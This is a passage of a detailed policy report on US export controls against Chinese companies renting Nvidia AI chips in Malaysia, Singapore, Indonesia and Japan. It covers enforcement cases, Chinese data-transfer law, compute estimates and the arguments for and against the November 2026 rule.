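The case has since reached companies further down the supply chain. In November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a man linked to two companies that had acquired 917 servers from one of the original four, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If these were standard eight-chip machines, they held about 7,300 chips. Police allege that he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000. Five people and six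 companies now face charges, and no convictions appear in the reports. A distributor that buys from another reseller can therefore be at risk even if it made no false statement itself.

### Indonesia, Thailand and Japan

None of the other main host countries is known to require a special permit for renting out AI chips. Thailand has a 2019 law on goods linked to weapons of mass destruction, while Indonesia has relied on general customs and trade rules. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act is broader and requires licences for exports of many advanced computers and for some technology transfers.

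Japan's law matters because Datasection has a site there and because BIS left Japan off its list of five higher-risk countries. Doing calculations for a foreign customer on a server that stays in Japan is not normally an export. But if Datasection lost its customer and sold the servers abroad, it might need a Japanese licence as well as an American one.

### How the hosts responded to the November rule

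The host governments had a strong reason to cooperate, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had threatened trade and licensing penalties for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the November 2026 rule. The rule's opening summary does not define that phrase, and a government that never asks who uses its data centres could reasonably worry that it is tolerating evasion.

Malaysia's position changed within two weeks. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, was not under investigation. Two days later he said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). But he also said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres, and wanted applicants to disclose who would run each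 site and how many AI chips it would import.

By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, and Johari was telling operators to comply with the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He planned to ask Washington how the licensing worked and what it meant for services to third parties, then inform all 117 approved data centre projects. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips. The next day a deputy minister promised a review of past shipments, with help from customs, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

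On 23 November the US Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix, to the Entity List (Wong, 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Malaysia's trade ministry then directed that operators not host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This goes further than the Entity List, which is usually read as still letting a listed company rent a server.

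Malaysia has a lot of money at stake with both the United States and China. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about $30 billion. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all sectors, but people in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

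Lenders reacted before BIS published the rule. Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stopped, and that they expected delays of up to six months. After the rule came out, one unnamed former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialise. Some of that capacity was speculative anyway. The manager said operators had reserved electricity early to lock in the price, because the likely profit outweighed the penalty for not using it.

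Singapore offered to help American officials carry out their own checks. According to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), Prime Minister Lawrence Wong expected the loss of transhipment business to be manageable, since only about 1% of Nvidia's chips are used in Singapore. He was more concerned about local companies that need the chips. On 17 November Singapore's digital minister met BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, and the two governments agreed to work on "trusted access" for users in Singapore.

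Indonesia first reviewed the likely effects of the US export curbs, CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) reported. By 27 November its government had prepared three measures in response, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Four days later, Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reported that Washington was ready to cooperate on secure exports. Such an arrangement could matter a good deal to Indosat and other Indonesian operators, which now need a licence for new chips even if they have no Chinese customers.

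### What data may leave China

Chinese law limits what a developer can train abroad, though the ban on private data leaving China that Tom's Hardware describes is not absolute. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, set the main thresholds for such transfers in March 2024. They are based on how many people's data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

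| Data leaving China | What most companies need |
|---|---|
| Data that officials have classed as "important" | A security assessment by the CAC |
| Personal data on at least 1 million people, or sensitive data on at least 10,000 | A security assessment by the CAC |
| Personal data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract filed with the CAC, or a certificate |
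| Personal data on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None of these |

Suppose the Shanghai company wants to train its chatbot in Jakarta on the conversations of five million Chinese users. It would need a security assessment, and would generally have to tell the users and get their separate consent. It could remove the personal details first, but this is hard to do reliably when people mention their employers and illnesses in ordinary sentences. Training on those conversations in China is usually simpler.

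The first and largest stage of training is easier to move, because it uses mostly public web pages, books and computer code. Public text also contains personal details, so a collection assembled in Shanghai could raise the same questions. But a developer can download much of this material directly to the foreign data centre, so it never leaves China. The CAC also exempts data that a company collected abroad, processed in China and sent out again, if the company added no Chinese personal data or "important" data. A Chinese online shop can therefore use its Brazilian customers' data abroad more freely than its Chinese customers' data.

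China's export rules can also apply to code. Since 2020 China has required a licence to export certain technology for personalised recommendations. BIS exempted recommender systems from its data centre rule, so China may be stricter than the United States here. It is less clear whether a company exports technology when it runs its own code on a server it rents abroad, without sharing the code.

Developers generally have to register a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering it to the Chinese public, whether they trained it in China or abroad.

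### How limits on foreign chips push companies abroad

China has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on projects further along case by case. The ban matters because local governments and state companies have paid for many of China's AI data centres.

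Private companies have also faced pressure. After Washington agreed to allow H200 sales, Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times. The Chinese government wants Huawei and other domestic chipmakers to have enough customers to improve their products, and it doesn't want AI companies to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

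These limits apply to the chips a company installs in China. Developers still lack a better chip for training, so a company that can't import Nvidia's chips has more reason to use them in Malaysia. Asia Times cites Beijing's preference for local chips as one reason Chinese companies look for Nvidia chips overseas. A developer can buy Huawei chips to run its chatbot in China, as officials want, and rent Blackwells abroad to train it.

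Access to chips abroad also affects China's import policy. Tan argues that remote access to the best chips makes Beijing feel less dependent on importing them. Beijing could be unenthusiastic about the H200 partly because Chinese companies were already renting better chips elsewhere. If the November 2026 rule cuts off most large rentals, Beijing will find it harder to keep H200s out.

Chinese officials have publicly defended this business. The commerce ministry's spokesperson accused Washington of interfering in "normal trade and cooperation" between Chinese and foreign companies, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Renting also involves less paperwork than owning, because a Chinese company that buys or builds a data centre abroad generally has to file the investment with the planning and commerce authorities,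 whereas rent is an ordinary business expense.

### Beijing's response and the rare-earth precedent

Four days after BIS issued its May 2026 guidance on overseas subsidiaries, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry urged the United States to "correct its erroneous practices" but threatened nothing specific, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

China responded more sharply in November. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that on the 17th, the day after BIS announced the rule, the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary steps" to protect Chinese interests. The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted. Neither ministry named a measure. The rule took effect two days later, so Beijing could already say Washington had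 persisted. But *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that the warning came only days before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump, and keeping the threat vague left room to bargain.

China has carried out such a threat before. In September 2025 BIS issued its 50% rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed Chinese firms. The next month China's commerce ministry announced controls on rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets. Under one of the new rules, some goods made outside China would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Tan notes that China was also responding to American tariffs.

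The retaliation worked, at least for a time. Both governments suspended their new measures for a year, and the 50% rule has been on hold since. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and American weapons makers depend on them. The November 2026 rule hurts large AI developers more directly than the 50% rule did, so Beijing has more reason to retaliate. But new rare-earth controls could also end the truce, and with it the suspension of the 50% rule.

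## How much computing power these routes supply

In April 2026, Chinese companies were using chips abroad with the combined computing power of about a million H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the most detailed estimate. That is more than half the computing power of all the AI chips inside China. Nobody has measured the total directly, and the estimate ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100s.

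BIS has not published a figure for how much computing power these routes supply. The Next Web reports that its enforcement staff began a review in late July 2026 and are listing countries with black markets that send restricted chips to China and, separately, countries where Chinese companies use such chips remotely. Cloud companies know more about their own customers, but the four major American ones would not tell ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, how much of their computing power serves Chinese companies. Analysts have to rely on press reports, company filings and statistical models.

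### Converting chips into H100 equivalents

Analysts usually count chips in H100 equivalents, because 1,000 B200s can do far more computation than 1,000 A100s. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips.

For ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, the steps are:

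1. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second, and an H100 about 1,979 trillion.
2. 4,500 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.27, so one B200 counts as 2.27 H100s.
3. 36,000 × 2.27 ≈ 82,000 H100 equivalents.

ChinaTalk uses a factor of 2.5, which suits the slightly faster GB200 and would give 90,000.

The measure leaves out memory, networking and software. The H20, for example, counts as only about 15% of an H100, but according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models because of its high memory bandwidth.

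### Estimates of rented chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use about 1,026,000 H100 equivalents of computing power abroad. To get this figure, ChinaTalk gave each cluster that they reportedly use a range of possible sizes. The range is narrow for INF's cluster, whose chip count is known, and wide for the cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, which is the largest source of uncertainty. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. The estimate is the median total from a simulation that drew random values from all these ranges many times.

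The multiplier is necessarily a guess. The total includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad themselves, so some of the chips may belong to their subsidiaries. The total is therefore better read as an estimate of all remote use, whoever owns the chips.

Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published in May 2026, gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100 equivalents for the computing power China rents, based on rentals that journalists and companies have disclosed. The upper bound of 9 million is all the computing power available for commercial rent worldwide. King thinks the real figure is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate. The upper bound shows only that the supply was large enough for Chinese customers to rent more than a million.

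The Center for Technology and Statecraft's figures for American data centres allow a rough check of ChinaTalk's worldwide total. If ByteDance's estimated 136,000 H100 equivalents there were all of China's remote access in the United States, which is about 13% of the worldwide total, that total would be about 1.05 million, very close to ChinaTalk's. But the ByteDance estimate has such a wide range that the same calculation gives anything from 175,000 to 3.5 million, which means the close match is partly luck.

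A second ChinaTalk article with the same title based its estimate on demand, meaning the computing power Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users. The result was about 2.8 million H100 equivalents for chips in China and abroad combined, the same total as in the first article. The two analysts didn't share their numbers until they had finished, so their agreement supports the total, though not the share that is abroad.

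Company spending plans are less useful for estimating how much computing power these routes supply. UBS estimates that China's largest cloud companies made $57 billion of capital investment in 2025, but that figure mostly leaves out rented chips, because the chips' owners pay for them. Spending abroad may also be for foreign customers. Goldman Sachs reports that these companies earn 90 to 95% of their revenue in China but plan more data centres because they expect growth overseas.

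### Did subsidiaries buy hundreds of thousands of chips?

BIS's May 2026 guidance on overseas subsidiaries prompted a widely repeated claim that these subsidiaries had already bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) attributes the claim to one unnamed source who spoke to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported the day the guidance was issued that the number of chips was unclear.

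Tom's Hardware refers to chips in its headline but to servers in the text. The source almost certainly meant chips. Even 200,000 servers of eight chips each would hold 1.6 million chips, which would cost about $69 billion at the roughly $43,000 per chip that Indosat paid for INF's racks. That is almost a third of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026.

Purchases of 200,000 B200s would have cost about $8.7 billion and supplied as much computing power as 455,000 H100s. That is possible, since Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate alone reportedly acquired $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment, but nothing else supports the claim. The large deals journalists have documented are mostly rentals from operators with no known Chinese parent, and purchases on this scale by Chinese subsidiaries should have left more evidence. If the claim is true, ChinaTalk's total probably already includes some of the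 chips, so adding the two figures would count those chips twice.

### The 366% rise in shipments to Malaysia

Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports a 366% increase in AI chip shipments, based on Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia, which rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025. The opening for subsidiaries, which Tom's Hardware suggested as a possible explanation, can't account for the increase because BIS did not announce that it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule until May 2025. Buyers may have been stocking up before that rule's deadline, which would have affected Malaysian and American companies as well as Chinese ones.

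The customs category behind the figure covers laptops and tablets as well as servers, so it doesn't measure AI chips alone either. If the whole $1.47 billion increase had been spent on Blackwell servers, it would have bought about 34,000 chips at INF's price, far fewer than hundreds of thousands. But the surge lasted longer than a month. Huang and Lin report that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024.

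Trade figures record the type of goods, their value and the countries they moved between, but not who ultimately uses them. A server that an American cloud company imports into Johor for its own customers looks the same in these figures as one that a Malaysian operator will rent to ByteDance. The operator can also replace a local tenant with a Chinese one, and trade figures won't show the change because no goods cross a border. Rising imports are therefore evidence of how much computing power Malaysia has, but only indirect evidence of how much China uses.

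Trade statistics are more useful for detecting smuggling, because smuggled chips have to cross another border. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, since countries can record the same goods differently. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used individual shipping records and found only 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total.

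Smuggled chips are separate from the computing power Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate excludes rented computing power. SemiAnalysis's figure is higher. Nanos and colleagues write that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China, which would be about 1.4 million H100 equivalents if they were as efficient as OpenAI's.

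### Compared with chips in China and American fleets

The Chinese figures below come from ChinaTalk. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover all the computing power the two companies used at the end of 2025, most of it rented.

| Computing power | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Chinese companies use abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
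| Chinese-made chips in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips China imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| OpenAI's fleet | 1,743,000 | 1.25 million to 2.2 million |
| Anthropic's fleet | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1.7 million |

On these figures, access abroad adds 56% to the computing power inside China. The proportion is higher if smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers are excluded. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves both out and finds that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or a little over a million H100 equivalents. Access abroad would nearly double that total.

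Chinese companies together had less computing power abroad than Anthropic had in total, and about 59% as much as OpenAI, and they have to divide it among themselves. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would be less than 5% of OpenAI's fleet, and INF's is tiny by comparison. Tan therefore thinks it is still unclear how much remote access matters for individual renters.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips outside China for large-scale training, because data takes time to travel long distances. This seems wrong for a single large cluster. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other, and engineers in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for a progress report. The delay matters more if a company trains one model across several distant sites.

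Chips inside China aren't all in one place either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China compares better on total data-centre capacity, but that includes ordinary computing as well as AI. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, and notes that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

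These estimates go out of date quickly because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Chinese companies were probably using well over a million H100 equivalents abroad by the time the November 2026 rule took effect.

### Which Chinese models were trained abroad

The Financial Times reported, citing sources with direct knowledge of the work, that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained Qwen and Doubao partly in Southeast Asia, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. The clusters typically used H100- and A100-family chips, according to TechSpot, so the models did not depend on Blackwells.

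The case of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is less certain. The official who accused Moonshot in July was Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He wrote that Moonshot had used GB300s, a Blackwell product, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He published no evidence that the chips were used for K3, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

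A large foreign cluster can greatly shorten training. At 40% of their peak speed, ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s could perform 10^26 operations in about 18 days, compared with more than five years for a cluster at BIS's limit.

### How much of the progress comes from rented chips

Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are now close to the best American models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

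Computing power alone can't explain a gap that small. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a company three months behind OpenAI would have about 70% of its computing power. All the chips that Chinese companies use abroad add up to only 59% of OpenAI's computing power, and no single Chinese developer has all of them. Chinese developers must be getting more out of each chip, learning from American models, or both.

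*China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, describes Chinese companies responding to scarce computing power with their own innovations. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.4 in November with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion.

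The other method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Z.AI had planned to release its larger GLM-5.5 in November, but that better safeguards against distillation at American companies helped to delay it. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

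No one can assign each factor a percentage, because the factors depend on each other. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and developers need chips to train on the answers they collect from a rival's model. A company that lost its rented chips would therefore also make slower progress on algorithms and gain less from distillation.

Moonshot's expectations are the most direct evidence of how much renting contributes. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects to need twelve or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. If all six months depend on computing power, doubling the time would mean that about half of Moonshot's supply is abroad. If only three months do, those three would have to become nine, which would mean that two-thirds of the supply is abroad.

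In the week BIS announced the rule, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. That sum would rent about 1,850 B200s for three years at the $3.09 an hour per chip that Datasection's customer agreed to pay in 2025, which is more than five times the number that fit within BIS's limit.

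The delay could be shorter than forecast, because the forecast is for a complete cut-off and the rule still allows small rentals. Moonshot might also find more chips in China or use its remaining ones better. But if the forecast is right, Moonshot's models would fall further behind, even with each new one as close to the frontier at release as before. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. With a year between releases, the average age is six months, so the typical gap would grow by about three months.

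## The arguments for closing these routes and for leaving them open

If the November 2026 rule delays Moonshot's next models by several months, its supporters will count that as a success, while Nvidia and many Asian data-centre companies will see lost business. The two sides mostly agree on how Chinese companies were using rented chips but disagree about what will happen without the rentals, so many of their arguments are predictions.

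### If selling a chip is banned, why allow renting it?

Representative Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the House version of the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). He is right about training, because a developer in Hangzhou gets the same model whether its B200s are in Hangzhou or Tokyo.

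But Washington could also have made its policy consistent by allowing more sales. In January 2026 BIS made it easier to license H200s for China, and the House voted to restrict remote access in the same week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called these "mixed signals" about US goals. Consistency is a reason to close these routes only if there is already a good reason to keep the computing power from Chinese companies.

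### Military and intelligence uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives military and intelligence work as its main reason for restricting the chips. Tan adds that the Pentagon uses the same chips in projects on automated targeting. This is good evidence that the chips have military uses, but it doesn't show that China's armed forces have benefited from renting them. The press reports on INF and ByteDance describe commercial work, and Shenzhen University spent only about $28,000.

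Supporters of the rule can answer that a model trained for one purpose can later be used for others. Suppose a Chinese retailer trains a model in Osaka that turns out to be good at writing software. Once the weights are in China, a military institute could adapt the model to look for flaws in foreign networks. BIS's 2025 warning would not have covered the original training, because the warning depended on knowledge of a military or weapons use.

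The institute could also start from a model trained in China or an American model with published weights. The rental helps only to the extent that the model from Osaka is better than those. Nobody has published a measurement of that difference, so the military argument is plausible but rests mainly on prediction.

### Helping the rivals of American AI companies

Supporters also make a commercial argument, which Tan sets out. American companies have spent billions of dollars developing their models. If Chinese developers can use American chips to match those models sooner and more cheaply, they can take customers around the world. Moonshot reportedly expects that its major releases would take at least twice as long without rentals. This is the best evidence that rentals matter here, but it is a forecast from unnamed people.

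Nvidia replies that access to American chips ties foreign developers to American technology. The argument has some merit, since engineers who have written their software for Nvidia chips need time to rewrite it for Huawei's. But the tie is looser than Nvidia suggests, because a developer can train a model on Blackwells in Malaysia and then run it on Huawei chips in China.

American companies have opposing interests in this dispute. Anthropic is among the leading supporters of tight controls, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China. Anthropic's models compete with Moonshot's, while Nvidia supplies chips for the data centres where Moonshot would like to rent. Neither company is neutral, though its commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong.

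### Bargaining with Beijing

The United States can offer to relax export controls in return for things it wants from China. Tan notes that it secured continued access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending the 50% rule. Rentals weaken its bargaining position, because Beijing has less reason to make concessions for H200s when Chinese companies can use Blackwells in Johor. On this argument, closing the rental route makes every chip licence more valuable, especially for chips only slightly better than China's own.

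An older view is that governments should not bargain over export controls at all. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that governments traditionally adjusted controls only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threats changed. If the United States would lift a restriction in exchange for magnets, it is harder to argue that the restriction is essential to national security, and allies have less reason to copy it.

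Bargaining with China can also hinder enforcement. According to ABC News, President Trump suggested in November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, which US officials suspected of diverting chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Before the rule, one argument for waiting was that Washington could cut Chinese companies off only once, as Tan noted. The rule gives BIS more flexibility by letting it grant or refuse licences case by case. But a Chinese developer that has lost one cluster will be reluctant to depend on another, even a licensed one.

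China may also retaliate, as it did with rare earths in 2025. In *Nvidia*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Stuttaford (2026) welcomed the restrictions as "good (and overdue) news" but raised the same worry.

### What the United States gains from rentals

It is easier to cut a Chinese company off from a server in Johor than from one in Shenzhen. There is now good evidence for this, since suppliers and banks began pulling back from Chinese tenants within days of the rule, three months before existing operators need licences.

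But a tenant that loses access to the chips could still keep the models it has already trained on them. INF's 32 racks were in Jakarta by October 2025. If INF keeps them running at 40% of their peak speed until the deadline on 17 February 2027, they will have performed about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

Rentals also earn American companies money without putting chips in China. Nvidia has argued that export controls "forfeited the world's second-largest commercial market to foreign competitors" and that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next", according to The Next Web.

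The warning about Asia is a prediction, and it overstates what the rule does. Nvidia can still sell to Japan without a licence if the operator has no large Chinese tenants, and it can sell to Malaysia with a licence. SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business equals about 11% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter. Most of that money would have gone to operators, probably over several years, and other customers may take some of the capacity.

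In early November, Nvidia itself also reportedly limited how much operators could rely on Chinese revenue. Udinmwen quoted one response: "It will definitely hurt business".

Leaving the route open may also let American agencies gather intelligence on what Chinese developers are building on American companies' servers. Tan thinks it is unclear how valuable this would be, and that Congress should examine the question before closing the route. The argument is much weaker when the servers belong to an Indonesian operator than when they belong to Amazon or Microsoft.

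One possible compromise is to let Chinese companies rent American chips, but only from American companies. In one of Rhodium Group's two scenarios for US policy, the largest American cloud companies provide this access. Its analysts think the US government would still have to end unregulated rentals elsewhere, because Chinese companies could otherwise keep using operators over which it has less influence.

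### Does restriction speed up China's chip industry?

Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls will make China self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also expects the loss of remote access to speed up the development of Chinese alternatives. A developer that can't rent Blackwells will buy more Huawei chips, which gives Huawei more money and more customers reporting problems.

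But Beijing was already pushing companies towards domestic chips while large rentals were lawful, so the rule can only add to that push, and nobody knows by how much. Chinese chipmakers' output also depends on their factories and equipment, which extra demand can't improve quickly.

Rhodium Group modelled how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030, counting chips that those companies use remotely.

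| US policy | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rentals through large American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures allow a rough test of Huang's argument. Suppose strict controls were the only reason that Chinese production grew quickly. The American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold, the same as under looser controls with slow Chinese growth. In 2027 it would be larger under strict controls, at 12-fold compared with sevenfold. Even if Huang were right about their effect, strict controls would therefore not reduce the American lead before 2030, although China would end the decade with a stronger chip industry.

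The figures are projections, and the strict scenario includes much more than the November rule, but they help clarify what the two sides disagree about. Rhodium Group says the central question is how soon AI systems will be able to build their own successors without human help, and whether the first country to get there will gain a decisive lead. If it happens within a few years and the lead is decisive, a temporary advantage in computing power could be worth a great deal. If AI develops more gradually, as Huang expects, the strength of China's chip industry after 2030 matters more.

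Anthropic also makes a safety argument. It wants American developers to be able to slow down as this point approaches, and argues that they can reasonably do so only if China slows down too.

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, written for CSIS two months before the rule, Wessner (2026) argued that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. He recommended combining targeted restrictions with steady investment in American innovation.

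Data centres in other countries could also switch to Chinese chips. Tan reports the argument that checking customers raises operators' costs and may make Chinese suppliers more attractive. For now, those suppliers have very few chips to export, so a Malaysian operator would struggle to replace 1,000 B200s with Huawei products. The risk is greater over the next decade, because analysts expect Southeast Asia's market for rented data-centre space to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

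### Can an operator know whom it serves, and why?

Suppose a Singaporean company asks an operator in Tokyo for 1,000 B200s. The operator looks up the company's owner and finds only a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Alibaba's arrangement for using chips in Malaysia has this structure, according to The Next Web. The Cayman Islands don't publish companies' shareholder registers, so the operator has to ask the customer for a group ownership chart and check it against audited accounts or a listed parent's filings. Checking is fairly easy if the parent is Alibaba, which publishes annual reports, but much harder if it is a private start-up.

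The operator can refuse to sign until it is satisfied, and legal fees are small compared with a $100 million lease. Checking customers is a heavier burden for a cloud company with thousands of small ones. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, an analysis for the law firm Crowell & Moring, Wise (2026) expected cloud companies to need stricter customer checks and records of individual transactions.

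Tan suggested checking known Entity List companies and their affiliates first, and auditing other customers that use more than a set amount of computing power. BIS's limit could work this way if it applies to each Chinese customer separately, but if it applies to all of them together, an operator also has to identify the small Chinese customers.

Measuring use is easier. An operator knows how many chips it has reserved for each tenant, and can add them up across its own sites. In a shared cloud, the software that assigns work to machines records which account used which chips and when. The cautious method is to count each tenant's peak use, since an average could hide a short period above the limit. But an operator cannot see what its tenant rents from a competitor, so neither operator would know if the tenant connected their two sites to train one model.

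The exemption for recommender systems is the hardest part to check. A large training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for weeks, while a system that picks videos for viewers gets busier when more people are watching. An operator can see these patterns in its electricity and network data without reading the customer's files. But a company also has to train its recommender system, and that can look like any other training run.

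Tan warned that controls based on what customers do would make cloud companies responsible for distinguishing harmless work from risky training runs. Most operators will probably rely on separate clusters and written promises, which don't prove what a customer's code does.

### Does BIS have the staff?

BIS probably can't enforce restrictions on these routes if it has to find most violations itself. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office that BIS was already stretched by its work on hardware exports. The November rule adds applications from operators with large Chinese tenants and from sellers whose buyers in the five named countries have no American parent.

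BIS expected its January policy on H200s to bring about 100 applications a year. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects, and if each one without an American parent placed a few orders, they could produce more applications than that. Officials may have to check several layers of ownership and a list of tenants for each application.

Private companies will do much of the enforcement. Some suppliers already refuse to supply chips to any operator with Chinese tenants, at no expense to BIS. But this shuts out small tenants that BIS chose not to restrict, and suppliers won't catch a customer that lies convincingly about its parent company. BIS would still have to investigate those cases, often in countries where its agents need the local government's permission to work.

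The threat of losing access to American chips is strongest against operators that plan to expand. A company that already has the chips it needs for the next four years has less to lose, though it may still depend on Nvidia for repairs and on banks that don't want trouble with Washington. Tan predicted that host countries would object to American authority over data centres on their territory, but Malaysia has so far told its operators to comply.

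### Is BIS regulating a service?

BIS's legal case is strongest for new shipments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and it has long required licences for items bound for prohibited weapons work. Its new requirement works the same way, since a server maker needs permission to ship a product for a particular use. Six months before the rule, Tan wrote that BIS could restrict foreign rentals by putting conditions on chip exports. The Next Web was more doubtful in August, because BIS had built its powers around the movement of goods.

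The case is weaker for chips that are already abroad. If an operator in Tokyo replaces a Japanese carmaker with a Hangzhou AI developer as a customer, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The operator could reply that it still holds the servers and uses them to sell computing power, so only the customer has changed. BIS could answer that designing cars and training a Chinese company's AI model are different uses. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

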